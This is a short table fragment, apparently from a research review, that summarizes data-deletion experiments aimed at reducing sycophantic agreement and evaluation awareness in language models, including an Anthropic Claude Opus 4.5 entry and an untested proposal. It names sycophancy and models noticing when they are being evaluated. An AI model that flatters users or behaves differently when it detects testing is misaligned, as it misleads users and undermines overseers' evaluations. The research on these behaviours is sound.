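| *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* | Delete up to 60,000 of about 260,000 preference pairs | Less sycophancy | No reduction |
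| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Delete suspected categories of data and environments | Less evaluation awareness | VEA fell early, then returned to about Sonnet 4.5's level |
| No known study | Delete SFT examples with the highest scores for VEA | Less VEA | Not tested |
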